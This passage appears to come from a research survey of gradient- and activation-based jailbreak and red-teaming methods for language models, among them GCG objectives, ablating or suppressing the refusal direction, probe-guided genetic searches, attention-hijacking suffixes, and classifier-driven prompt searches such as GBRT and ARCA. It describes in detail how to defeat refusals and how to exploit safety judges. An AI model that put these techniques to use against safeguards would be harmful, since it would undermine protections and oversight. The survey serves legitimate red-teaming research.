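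*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* drops the fixed opening as the measure of success. At each step, the attack generates a few replies, has a judge model score how harmful they are, and makes the high-scoring replies more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. With this objective, GCG's attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 35% to 73%. In a separate test, random token replacements selected by the new objective did much better than gradient-guided replacements selected by the old one, so the objective mattered more than the gradient. The same judge guided the GCG search and measured its success, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

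Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, describe the failure of token forcing as "target string overfitting". They write the probability of success as, in essence,

P(success) ≈ P(good opening) × P(success | good opening)

The approximation leaves out the rare replies that begin with a refusal and comply anyway. An optimised suffix mainly raises the first factor, while readable instructions can also raise the second. The attack combines both methods and reaches 88% on Llama-2-7B.

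These papers all compare themselves with GCG, which makes it possible to see how much the test conditions matter. The table gives the figures for Llama-2-7B:

| Reported by | GCG | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Sklar | 56% | 96% |
| Wang and colleagues | 44% | 88% |
| *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* | 32% | 56% |
| Zhu and colleagues (20-token suffix) | 13% | 26% |

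GCG's score varies from 13% to 56% on the same model, depending on the requests, the settings and the judge. The improved attack in one row scores no higher than plain GCG in another. Each paper's comparison is evidence that its change helped, but the right-hand column can't be used to rank the four attacks.

Other researchers have improved the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists attacks that start from better suffixes, train a generator on suffixes that have already worked, or place the optimised tokens elsewhere in the prompt. Its own method runs many short searches and continues the most promising, which is a reasonable way to deal with local optima, a problem EPO also has. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes tokens that contribute little, which cut running time by 17% and perplexity by 24% without reducing the ASR. A suffix with a perplexity of 100,000 would still be gibberish after a 24%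 reduction. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI coding agents, given more than 30 earlier methods, produced searches that reached lower token-forcing losses, mostly by recombining existing ideas.

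## Does targeting the model's internal refusal signal work better?

Token forcing rewards a particular opening to the model's reply, and most of the objectives that replaced it also score the reply. If a model computes internally whether to refuse, a search could target that computation instead. Results so far are mixed. In the most detailed test, suppressing the refusal signal removed most of the stock refusal phrases, but almost none of the replies fulfilled the request. Another attack that suppresses refusals reportedly had much higher success rates, including on closed models.

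### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found the signal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. They ran both sets through a chat model and recorded the residual stream at each layer and at several token positions. As Cakar, Guan and Kehe set it out in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, the refusal direction for one layer and position is the difference between the two averages:

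r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual requests and leaves what consistently differs between the two sets. That difference could be a signal to refuse or just the vocabulary of harmful requests. Each layer and position gives its own candidate, and the method selects one whose removal greatly reduces refusals.

Arditi and colleagues then applied the two causal tests described earlier for French replies. When they ablated the direction at every layer, models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, models refused harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga. They reported these results for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The direction therefore helps cause refusals and doesn't merely track harmful topics.

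An attacker who can ablate the refusal direction by changing the model's activations or weights doesn't need a special prompt. But a prompt that suppressed the same direction might also work on a closed model, where the attacker can only send text. If r̂ is the refusal direction rescaled to length 1, the search for such a prompt has to make x · r̂ as low as possible. This is activation maximisation with the sign reversed, because lowering x · r̂ is the same as raising x · (−r̂).

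### Five ways to suppress it

Cakar and colleagues built this idea into Activation-Guided GCG, which keeps GCG's search but drops the target reply. They tested five objectives on Llama-2-7B, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had extracted at the last token position of layer 14. Writing s for x · r̂, the search minimises one of these quantities:

| Objective | Quantity to minimise |
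|---|---|
| Single | s² at layer 14, last position |
| Negative | s at layer 14, last position |
| Layer | Average of s² over all positions at layer 14 |
| Token | Average of s² over all layers at the last position |
| All | Average of s² over all layers and positions |

Only Negative is activation maximisation in the strict sense. The other four objectives are lowest when s is zero, so they penalise overshooting, as FLRT's matching loss does. If a suffix moves s from 4 to −2, Negative falls throughout, while Single falls until s reaches zero and then rises. Zero may not be typical of harmless requests, though. If s averages 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, a suffix that brings s to zero has pushed it past the harmless average.

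The All objective applies the layer 14 direction unchanged to every other layer, where it may represent something else. It also gives little weight to the site that Single targets. With 32 layers and 50 token positions, that site contributes one of 1,600 terms.

For each objective, Cakar and colleagues ran 200 steps on AdvBench requests to produce one universal suffix, then tried it on new harmful requests. They judged the replies in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, with Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) and with the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark. The table gives the attack success rate according to each judge:

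| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direct ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Even with no attack, phrase matching counts 39% of replies as successes because they contain none of the stock refusal phrases, yet neither classifier judged any of those replies harmful. The All suffix raises the phrase-matching figure to 91%, but HarmBench's classifier judges only 1% of the replies harmful. At least 90% of the replies therefore avoided the stock phrases without giving the harmful answer. They might refuse in other words, change the subject or make no sense.

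Llama-2 can often write a full answer when the refusal direction is ablated (62% on HarmBench), so the direction itself isn't the main obstacle. Ablation changes only that direction and leaves the request intact, whereas a suffix also changes much else in the residual stream. None of the five objectives favours a suffix that keeps the request intelligible, and a model is unlikely to refuse a message it can't interpret as a request. Token forcing partly avoids this problem because its target opening repeats the request.

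Cakar and colleagues conclude from the phrase-matching results that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at one site, which suggests that the model represents refusal across many layers and positions. They also suggest that broader objectives may simply give the search more gradient information. The results from HarmBench's classifier don't support the ranking, since Single scores higher than All. But that difference, which would amount to three replies on 100 requests, is too small to support the opposite conclusion.

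The comparison with GCG is also limited. Plain GCG scored 0% on both classifiers, although Zou and colleagues reported 84% on the same model with a universal suffix. Their judge was more lenient, but this experiment's 200 steps were probably also too few. The experiment shows that most of the refusal-based objectives remove refusal phrases faster than token forcing does, but not which would produce more useful answers in a longer search.

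### Stronger results from IRIS

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, had already reported much better results. Their objective, IRIS, makes GCG-style searches deactivate what they call the model's "safety feature". The reported success rates on models other than the one used for the search are high:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
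| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% |
| deepseek-reasoner | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| o3-mini | 66% |
| o1-mini | 54% |
| o1-preview | 48% |

FLRT's universal prompt reached only 12% on GPT-4o, although the requests and judges may not be comparable. An earlier workshop version of the IRIS work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), also tested the Circuit Breaker defence. A suffix optimised on Llama-3 succeeded against it 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GCG even with white-box access.

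It is less clear how much of the transfer to closed models comes from suppressing refusals. The workshop version also reports that ordinary GCG suffixes can be universal and transferable even when optimized on a single model and a single request. IRIS strengthens an effect that token forcing already produces, so its success rate on GPT-4o does not isolate the contribution of the internal target. The tenfold gap on the defended model is more informative because it is measured against a GCG baseline.

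IRIS and Activation-Guided GCG were tested on different models and with different judges, so their figures can't show why IRIS did so much better. It may be because IRIS builds on attacks that already work, whereas Activation-Guided GCG drops the target reply, the only part of GCG's objective that refers to the content of the request.

Winninger and colleagues developed a more general method, Subspace Rerouting, in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025). The method identifies regions of activation space associated with refusal or acceptance, then uses gradients to find a prompt that moves the model's activations out of the refusal region. One version defines the regions with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Another uses a steering direction, and a third uses attention. A region can capture patterns that a single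 direction misses. But activations can also leave the refusal region because the prompt no longer expresses the original request, so a convincing test still has to judge the model's replies.

### Using a probe to guide a genetic search

A probe can also guide a search that doesn't use gradients. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse a request. They used 4,982 requests of a kind models tend to refuse and 5,000 ordinary ones. To stop the probes from relying on style, they had a language model rewrite requests from each set in the style of the other. They also kept similar requests from appearing in both the training and test sets. In each of three models, the best probes in the first half of the layers were more than 99% accurate.

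They then put the probes into AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from a handwritten jailbreak template and repeatedly changes its wording. AutoDAN normally scores each variant by the probability of an affirmative opening, which requires running the whole model. The new version runs only the first few layers and uses the score

fitness = −P(refusal | activations at the chosen layer)

The highest-scoring variants then go through the full model, and GPT-5-mini judges the replies. The search ends when the judge accepts a reply or the budget runs out. A human who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with 98 of 100 of them.

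On Llama-3.2-3B, the handwritten template alone succeeded on 34% of requests, while both AutoDAN and the best probe-guided search reached 100%. The probe cut the time per round from 0.69 to 0.36 seconds. On Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the template reached 4%, AutoDAN 87% and the best probe-guided search 96%. The refusal signal therefore seems to be a good target.

A control experiment suggests that targeting the refusal signal does not work better. Collu and colleagues reversed the score, so that the search favoured variants that the probe predicted the model would refuse. With a simple probe at the first layer, the success rate barely changed, staying at 96% on Llama and going from 93% to 92% on Qwen. With one of the later Llama probes, the reversed score did better, at 99% against 92%.

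The likely explanation is that the search gets many chances. It can run for up to 80 rounds on the smaller models, and the judge checks several full replies in each round, so even random rewording may eventually produce a jailbreak. The probe still saves time because it avoids running the whole model on every variant, but its predictions seem to contribute little to success on these two models.

Probe quality did matter on Qwen-3.6-27B, where the template alone never worked. Searches guided by first-layer probes reached only 28% and 32%, while searches guided by layer-10 probes reached 79% and 82%, close to AutoDAN's 89%. They also cut the time per round by 60% to 72%. Collu and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal becomes useful when jailbreaks are harder to find. Reversing the score on this model would help check this, but they report the reversal only for the two smaller models.

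Their results also show that a probe can predict refusal accurately without being useful for guiding a search. Probe accuracy was similar across most layers, so it didn't reliably indicate which layer would help the search. A probe can sort ordinary requests almost perfectly by their topic, but topic doesn't help it choose between a hundred rewordings of the same request.

Layer 10 probes often produced prompts that transferred better too. Prompts built on the 4B Qwen model with one of these probes worked on 81% of requests to Llama, compared with 61% for AutoDAN. On the 27B model, the figures were 36% and 15%. Collu and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers hold refusal signals that are less specific to one model. The reversed search would again be a useful comparison, because a score that doesn't help on the original model might still affect which kinds of prompt the search keeps.

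### Suffixes that capture attention

Suffixes from ordinary token forcing must also affect something inside the model, even though their objective specifies only the reply. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied how these suffixes affect attention. Chat software places a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, and information about the request can reach that position only through attention.

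At each position, an attention component divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. Suppose it normally gives 0.6 to the request and 0.4 to everything else. If a suffix receives 0.8, at most 0.2 is left for the request. The model may then have too little information about the harmful part of the request to trigger a refusal.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly 350 GCG suffixes dominated these formatting positions across 30 harmful requests. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated the positions more strongly, and the most universal ones consistently scored very high. The same pattern appeared when they included only attempts that the model had refused. This matters because a successful jailbreak might itself change the attention pattern and make the suffix seem more dominant than it was.

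Attention capture could also explain how a suffix weakens the refusal signal. If harmful words have little influence on the last position, x · r̂ should be lower there. The model can still answer because it can attend to the request again as it generates each word of the reply, but a suffix that blocks the request too thoroughly may prevent the model from answering it. The correlation across suffixes is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. A stronger test would reduce attention to a working suffix and check whether the refusal signal and the refusal both return.

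### One refusal mechanism or several?

Whether every refusal passes through one direction is contested, according to *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending models against ablation. All these attacks would be simpler if it did. The disagreement comes partly from conflating whether one direction is enough to control refusal with whether the model has only one mechanism for refusing.

There is good evidence that a single direction can have a large effect on refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped the refusal direction of one model into another with a different architecture and ablated it there. In three pairs of models, whichever model supplied the direction, this increased harmful replies about as much as ablating the other model's own direction. Mapping the direction from Mamba, which doesn't rely on attention, into Mistral gave a success rate of 60%, compared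 with 27% for a random direction. Refusal directions therefore seem to correspond across quite different models.

But the direction that comes from subtracting averages isn't the only one that works. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole families of refusal directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote each direction as

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. These combinations form a cone. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it, ablated each one and measured how often the model then complied. They found cones with up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in every model tested.

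This shows that no direction is uniquely responsible for refusal, but it doesn't show that there are five mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when its readings on b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 3, and a harmful request produces 2 on each. Ablating either direction lowers the total to 2 and prevents the refusal. Adding 4 along either direction would make the model refuse a harmless request. Both directions pass both causal tests, although they contribute to a single decision. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues argue that finding distinct mechanisms also requires checking for nonlinear effects.

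*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that, on all eight models tested, ablating several directions together produced a higher attack success rate than ablating one. Ablating a single direction evidently leaves some of the tendency to refuse in place, perhaps because that direction is an imperfect estimate of one mechanism, or because there are other mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or too vague. The directions differed, though similar kinds of refusal had similar directions. Yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Analysis with SAEs found a shared core of refusal latents,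 plus category-specific latents that affected the style of the refusal. Ablation left other refusal components in place, so the shared core doesn't account for all refusals.

Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This might help explain replies that contain no refusal phrases but don't give an answer, although Cakar and colleagues didn't measure a harmfulness direction in their experiments.

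#### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which prompts would succeed on five open models. On attack methods in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. To test transfer, they trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method averaged below 70% in most cases and often fell below chance. Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training, was an exception.

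These probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, which is different from detecting a refusal signal. They could do well on familiar attacks partly by recognising the method. If role-play prompts usually succeed and misspelled ones usually fail, a probe can learn to tell role-play from misspelling, which won't help with a new method. Even if the probes fail on new methods, the attacks might all suppress the same refusal mechanism later in the model.

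Kirch and colleagues showed that some of what the probes learned affects behaviour. They changed the model's activations until a probe predicted a successful jailbreak, while keeping performance on a general knowledge test close to normal. Changes guided by small neural networks raised compliance more than changes guided by linear probes, and nearly doubled the original success rate. This is evidence that a single linear direction doesn't capture everything relevant to compliance. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features could exist in a form their probes didn't detect.

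#### Choosing features by their effect

Kim and colleagues designed CRaFT to select features by their effect on the output instead of their activation. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that splits the work of the feed-forward networks into sparse features and follows the effects of those features into later layers. The direct influence of one feature on a later quantity u is

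influence = a × ∂u/∂a

where a is the feature's activation. CRaFT combines these influences along every path from a feature to the words that begin a refusal or an agreement. It does this on 100 harmful requests for which the model is almost equally likely to begin with "I" (usually a refusal) or "Okay". Both outcomes are possible for the same request, so this helps to separate the decision from the topic.

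On one benchmark, changing a feature chosen for its high activation gave a success rate of 3% or 5%, no better than the 5% without an attack. Choosing the feature by its influence instead raised the rate to 34% when Kim and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, and to 62% when they used the borderline requests. The most effective feature was in layer 3, well before the middle of the model.

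They compared CRaFT with other methods on Gemma 3 1B across four benchmarks. Llama Guard measured the success rate, and a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was, with refusals scoring zero:

| Method | Success rate | Answer score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| GCG | 12.1% | 0.65 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.9% | 0.60 |
| SAE latents chosen by activation | 41.4% | 1.37 |
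| CRaFT | 57.4% | 2.90 |

Removing the refusal direction made many more replies count as unsafe but hardly improved the answers. The classifier can label a reply unsafe even when it just repeats one phrase. The intervention also damaged the model, lowering its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 41 percentage points. CRaFT changed that score by 0.1 points. The poor result is therefore better evidence about this particular intervention on a small model than about refusal in general, especially since direct ablation produced useful answers on Llama-2.

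CRaFT's results don't establish how many refusal mechanisms there are. An early feature could help produce a refusal signal that later layers represent as one direction, and several other features could contribute to the same signal. The results do show that the direction with the largest average difference isn't always the best place to intervene. Like the ablation methods, CRaFT changes activations directly, so its success rate isn't evidence that a prompt could produce the same change.

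#### Training can change the geometry

Whether targeting the refusal signal works better may also depend on the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) represents each harmful request by the difference between its activation and the average activation for harmless requests. The refusal direction is the average of these differences. If two kinds of request have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and ablating that direction removes most of both. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and ablation leaves most of both.

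The paper reports that training a model to refuse with more varied openings can spread the differences over more dimensions and make ablation less effective. A prompt search that minimises the signal along one average direction could likewise drive s to zero while much of the refusal signal remained.

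## How does gradient-based red teaming generate prompts?

Developers who red-team a model want many different prompts that expose failures, preferably ones that ordinary users might type, whereas a jailbreak attacker needs only one prompt that gets the model to comply with a request. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for varied test questions in natural language, unlike the nonsensical strings that gradient searches tend to produce. Such questions needn't ask for anything harmful. The chatbot they tested gave offensive replies to one group of questions like "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

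*Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) presents GBRT, a method that searches for any short prompt whose reply a safety classifier rates as unsafe. GBRT uses the classifier's score as its target and starts without a request. Token forcing doesn't suit this aim well, because it needs a request and a chosen opening for the reply, and a red team may not know either in advance.

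### From the classifier back to the prompt

The classifier takes a prompt and a language model's reply and outputs the probability that the reply is safe. GBRT minimises that probability, which is the same as maximising the classifier's "unsafe" score. The maximised unit is therefore in the classifier rather than in the model that generates the reply. The search changes only the prompt and keeps both models' weights fixed.

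The difficulty is that a language model picks a whole token at every step of its reply, and gradients can't pass through that choice. GBRT gets around this by using Gumbel-Softmax blends for the reply as well as the prompt. Each iteration has four steps:

1. For each of six prompt positions, GBRT stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary. (They all start equal.) Gumbel-Softmax turns each list into a blend.
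2. The language model reads the blended prompt and predicts the first token of its reply. GBRT turns that prediction into another blend and feeds it back in as the next input, until the reply is four blended tokens long.
3. The classifier reads the blended prompt and reply and outputs a safety score.
4. The gradient of that score passes back through the classifier, the reply and the language model to the prompt probabilities, which then change slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

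The forward chain is

prompt probabilities → blended prompt → language model → blended reply → classifier → safety score

and the gradient follows it from right to left. If x is the list of prompt probabilities and G is the Gumbel-Softmax, then

x̃ = G(x)

ỹₜ = G(p(next token | x̃, ỹ₁ … ỹₜ₋₁))

L = p_safe(x̃, ỹ)

where x̃ is the blended prompt, ỹ is the blended reply and L is the loss. After the last iteration, GBRT takes the most probable token at each position as the finished prompt. The classifier has to accept blends of the language model's tokens, which is simplest if the two models share a vocabulary. Wichers and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, a Google chat model, for both.

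The prompt appears twice in the loss, so it can affect the score in two ways:

dL/dx̃ = ∂p_safe/∂x̃ + (∂p_safe/∂ỹ) × (∂ỹ/∂x̃)

The product at the end is the effect a red team wants, in which a change to the prompt makes the model write a less safe reply. The term before it is the prompt's direct effect on the classifier's score, which lets the search raise the score without changing the reply. For example, if the classifier had to decide whether a reply is about cats, a prompt full of cat words might raise its score even if the reply were only "Yes, I agree". The classifier still has a good reason to read the prompt, since agreeing with a racist statement is worse than agreeing with a weather report.

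Wichers and colleagues noticed this and built a version called GBRT-ResponseOnly, which always gives the classifier the word "Hi" in place of the prompt. The classifier can still misclassify a reply, but the prompt can no longer mislead it directly.

### Two ways to get more natural prompts

Nothing in this loss favours readable prompts. One variant, GBRT-RealismLoss, adds a penalty at each position of the prompt:

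realism loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v | earlier prompt tokens)

Here p(v) is the prompt's current probability for token v, and q(v) is the token's probability under an ordinary language model. This is the cross-entropy penalty from EPO, adapted to blends of tokens. If a position holds 0.7 of "dog" and 0.3 of "xylem", and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001, the penalty is about 4.4. Moving all the weight to "dog" lowers it to about 2.3.

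The other variant, GBRT-Finetune, trains a separate language model to write the prompts. This model receives a fixed instruction to suggest something that would make a language model say something unsafe, and its predicted token probabilities replace x. The gradient changes its weights, while a penalty keeps them close to their original values so that the model continues to write recognisable language. After training, it can produce new prompts without another search. However, the gradient doesn't pass through the model's own word choices, so training doesn't account for how an early word in a prompt affects the later ones.

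### Success, variety and coherence

Wichers and colleagues compared GBRT with the reinforcement-learning method of Perez and colleagues, in which a language model writes prompts and training makes the prompts with high "unsafe" scores more likely. This method uses only the score, so it doesn't need gradients from the target model or the classifier. The comparison also included human-written prompts from a public dataset.

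Each method supplied 200 prompts. A prompt counted as a success only if it was unique and a separate LaMDA classifier with eight billion parameters gave its reply an unsafe score above 0.9. The table shows the success rate when this classifier saw only the reply. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the prompts share, so lower values mean more variety. Two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

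| Method | Success rate | Self-BLEU | Cross-entropy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 12% | 0.24 | 11.18 | 1.73 |
| GBRT-RealismLoss | 62% | 0.08 | 7.94 | 2.29 |
| GBRT-ResponseOnly | 57% | 0.04 | 11.28 | 1.35 |
| GBRT-Finetune | 19% | 0.24 | 6.94 | 2.89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12% | 0.35 | 4.77 | 5.00 |
| Human-written | 4% | 0.01 | 4.56 | – |

Basic GBRT did no better than reinforcement learning, but two of its variants did about five times as well. Reinforcement learning produced perfectly coherent but repetitive prompts. Sampling 400 prompts instead of 200 raised the number of unique successes only from 22 to 24. In this test, the classifier was also given the prompt.

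The realism loss raised the success rate, which is surprising because a penalty normally makes the main target harder to reach. Wichers and colleagues think it helped by making the prompts more varied. The prompts were also very toxic, with an average human rating of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 1.00 for prompts from reinforcement learning. An abusive reply to an abusive prompt is still a fault in the model, but a red team learns less from it than from an offensive reply to an innocent question. GBRT-ResponseOnly found less toxic prompts (1.85), but they were the least coherent of all.

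None of the GBRT variants produced prompts that an ordinary user would be likely to type. Even with the realism loss, the prompts had a cross-entropy of 7.94 (a perplexity of about 2,800), and they often repeated words or ran them together. The comparison of success rates may somewhat favour GBRT over reinforcement learning, because Wichers and colleagues tuned each GBRT variant over 500 to 1,000 trials but tried only 40 combinations of settings for reinforcement learning. However, each reinforcement learning run took much longer.

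They then attacked a version of LaMDA that had been trained further to prefer safe replies. Basic GBRT succeeded with 20% of its prompts, GBRT-ResponseOnly with 3% and reinforcement learning with none. They did not run the realism-loss variant, which had been the most successful on the original model. The 20% is higher than the 12% on the less safe model, so it should be read with some caution. One possible reason for the increase is that they added their own rule to count an antisemitic use of triple parentheses as unsafe, because the independent classifier missed it. GBRT could make the safer model produce this pattern, so it may account for many of the successes.

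Training on the prompts gives better evidence that they are useful. Wichers and colleagues collected 224 successful prompts, trained the model to avoid unsafe replies to them, and repeated the searches. The success rate fell from 12% to 2% for GBRT and from 57% to 10% for GBRT-ResponseOnly. The same two methods had supplied the training prompts, so this doesn't establish that the model also became safer against other methods.

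### Finding harm or fooling the classifier

A search that maximises a classifier's score will exploit the classifier's mistakes if they are easier to reach than real failures. Wichers and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same prompts in several ways. The last column uses Perspective, a Google service that detects toxic language, to score the replies without the prompts.

| Method | Classifier used in the search | Independent classifier, prompt and reply | Independent classifier, reply only | Perspective |
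|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 71% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| GBRT-RealismLoss | 94% | 86% | 62% | 61% |
| GBRT-ResponseOnly | 24% | 42% | 57% | 21% |
| GBRT-Finetune | 22% | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

For basic GBRT, the success rate falls from 71% to 12% when a different classifier judges the reply alone. Some of the replies counted as unsafe were fragments of web formatting code. The realism-loss variant does much better, succeeding 62% and 61% of the time on the two strictest tests, so most of its successes probably involve unpleasant replies.

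GBRT-ResponseOnly scores better on the independent classifier than on the original one, so it seems to avoid the problem, but its rate drops to 21% on Perspective. Many of its replies concerned politics, and the LaMDA classifiers count opinions about political parties as unsafe. Perspective measures toxicity, which is a narrower category. Whether these replies are failures depends on what the developers want the model to avoid.

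The search also found a weakness in how the classifier handled German. All the prompts from GBRT-Finetune were in German, as were half of those from the realism-loss variant when it could use German tokens, although LaMDA had trained mainly on English. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the classifier wrongly rated some harmless German replies as unsafe. Translating the replies into English before scoring them lowered GBRT-Finetune's success rate from 24% to 19%. Removing German tokens from the vocabulary raised the realism-loss variant's success rate from 44% to 62%, and the earlier tables use that version.

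These checks are more thorough than a single score, but the human raters judged the prompts, not the replies. Nobody measured how many of the counted successes a person would consider harmful. The independent classifier also belongs to the same model family as the one used in the search, so it may share some of its mistakes.

*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later used the same objective for jailbreaking, maximising a safety model's "unsafe" score. Huang, Hu and colleagues describe this as a first for gradient-based attacks, although GBRT had used such a score a year earlier. Their method alternates between two steps. It changes a numerical representation of the reply until the safety model rates it as unsafe, then adjusts a suffix so that the target model's reply moves towards that representation. On Llama-3, the attack success rate was 95% when judged by the model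 that guided the search, but 82%, 64% and 56% when judged by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GCG scored 39% with the guiding model and averaged 38% with the other three, so the new attack's lead shrinks from 56 points to about 29 with judges that had no part in the search.

Human labels suggest that the problem can be much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected replies from several attacks that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts only 1,437 as harmful, which is 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.) It distinguishes two ways in which an attack can benefit from a judge's errors:

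- In explicit judge hacking, the judge's score guides the search, as in GBRT or the REINFORCE version of GCG.
- In implicit judge hacking, the attack makes so many attempts that some harmless replies get through by chance. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

The paper then tested four other judges on the labelled replies. One of them, JailJudge, had a 64% chance of scoring a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B above a harmless one when the attack was plain GCG, and a 48% chance, slightly worse than guessing, when it was the REINFORCE version. Every labelled reply had already passed one judge, so the sample leaves out the obvious refusals that are easy to classify. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. These results suggest that judges can be unreliable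 on borderline cases, and they count against using a second classifier as the only check.

### ARCA searches for the reply as well

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) ran into the same problem a year before GBRT. When they put a neural toxicity classifier in their objective, the search returned text that the classifier misclassified. They replaced it with a much simpler score that adds up a separate rating for each token. Strange combinations of words can't distort this score, but it misses harmful statements made of harmless words. Some of the prompts it rated non-toxic already contain insinuations about the person they name.

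Their method, ARCA, works with real tokens throughout and treats the reply as part of the search. It looks for a prompt x and an output o that maximise

φ(x, o) + λ × log p(o | x)

where φ scores the behaviour of interest, p(o | x) is the probability that the model gives the output after that prompt, and λ sets the balance between them. To find French prompts with English continuations, for example, φ adds a score for French in x to a score for English in o. A pair counts only if the model really does produce o when it always picks its most probable next token.

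ARCA shortlists and tests replacements much as AutoPrompt does, but the usual gradient estimate fails for output tokens. A token's embedding affects only later predictions, so the gradient contains no information about how likely the model was to produce that token. For the last output token, the gradient of log p(o | x) is zero. ARCA gets the token's likelihood from the model's next-token probabilities, which one forward pass provides for the whole vocabulary. It estimates the rest by averaging gradients at several randomly chosen tokens.

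Jones and colleagues first fixed the output and searched only for a prompt that would produce it. For three-token toxic outputs that at least one method could make GPT-2 produce, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and a Gumbel-Softmax method 4%. When the search had to find both a non-toxic prompt and a toxic output, ARCA found examples reliably and AutoPrompt never did. ARCA also found factual errors, such as "Florida governor" followed by "Rick Scott", who no longer held the office. Of 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic output, 20 also worked on the much larger GPT-3.

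With either ARCA or GBRT, a red team can describe a kind of failure without writing the prompt or the reply. ARCA avoids the rounding error from GBRT's blends, while GBRT can use a more capable classifier, at the risk of exploiting it. Both methods need white-box access to the target model and were tested on short texts and on models that are now several generations old.

### Training a model to red-team

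Perez and colleagues had started from a simpler idea, which was to ask a language model for questions. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, wrote half a million, and 3.7% drew replies from a Gopher-based chatbot that a classifier marked as offensive. That is a low rate, but it gave them more than 18,000 failures to examine. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to over 40% by minimising

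α × (drift from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

where the drift term penalises the attacker for predicting very different words from those it would have predicted at the start. With α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". With α = 0.4, the questions were less effective but about as varied and difficult as those of paid human testers. The classifier's mistakes matter here too, and Perez and colleagues recommend treating its results as candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

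Recent attackers can still repeat themselves or exploit flaws in how their attacks are scored. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made an eight-billion-parameter attacker more effective but didn't by itself make its attacks more varied. When the reward came from a single automated detector, the attacks became simpler and exploited the detector more. Using a range of language-model judges largely avoided this. Explicitly rewarding variety helped in some runs and made others collapse. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) combines an evaluator's score with a diversity penalty and a reward based on meaning, and trains the attacker and the defending model together.

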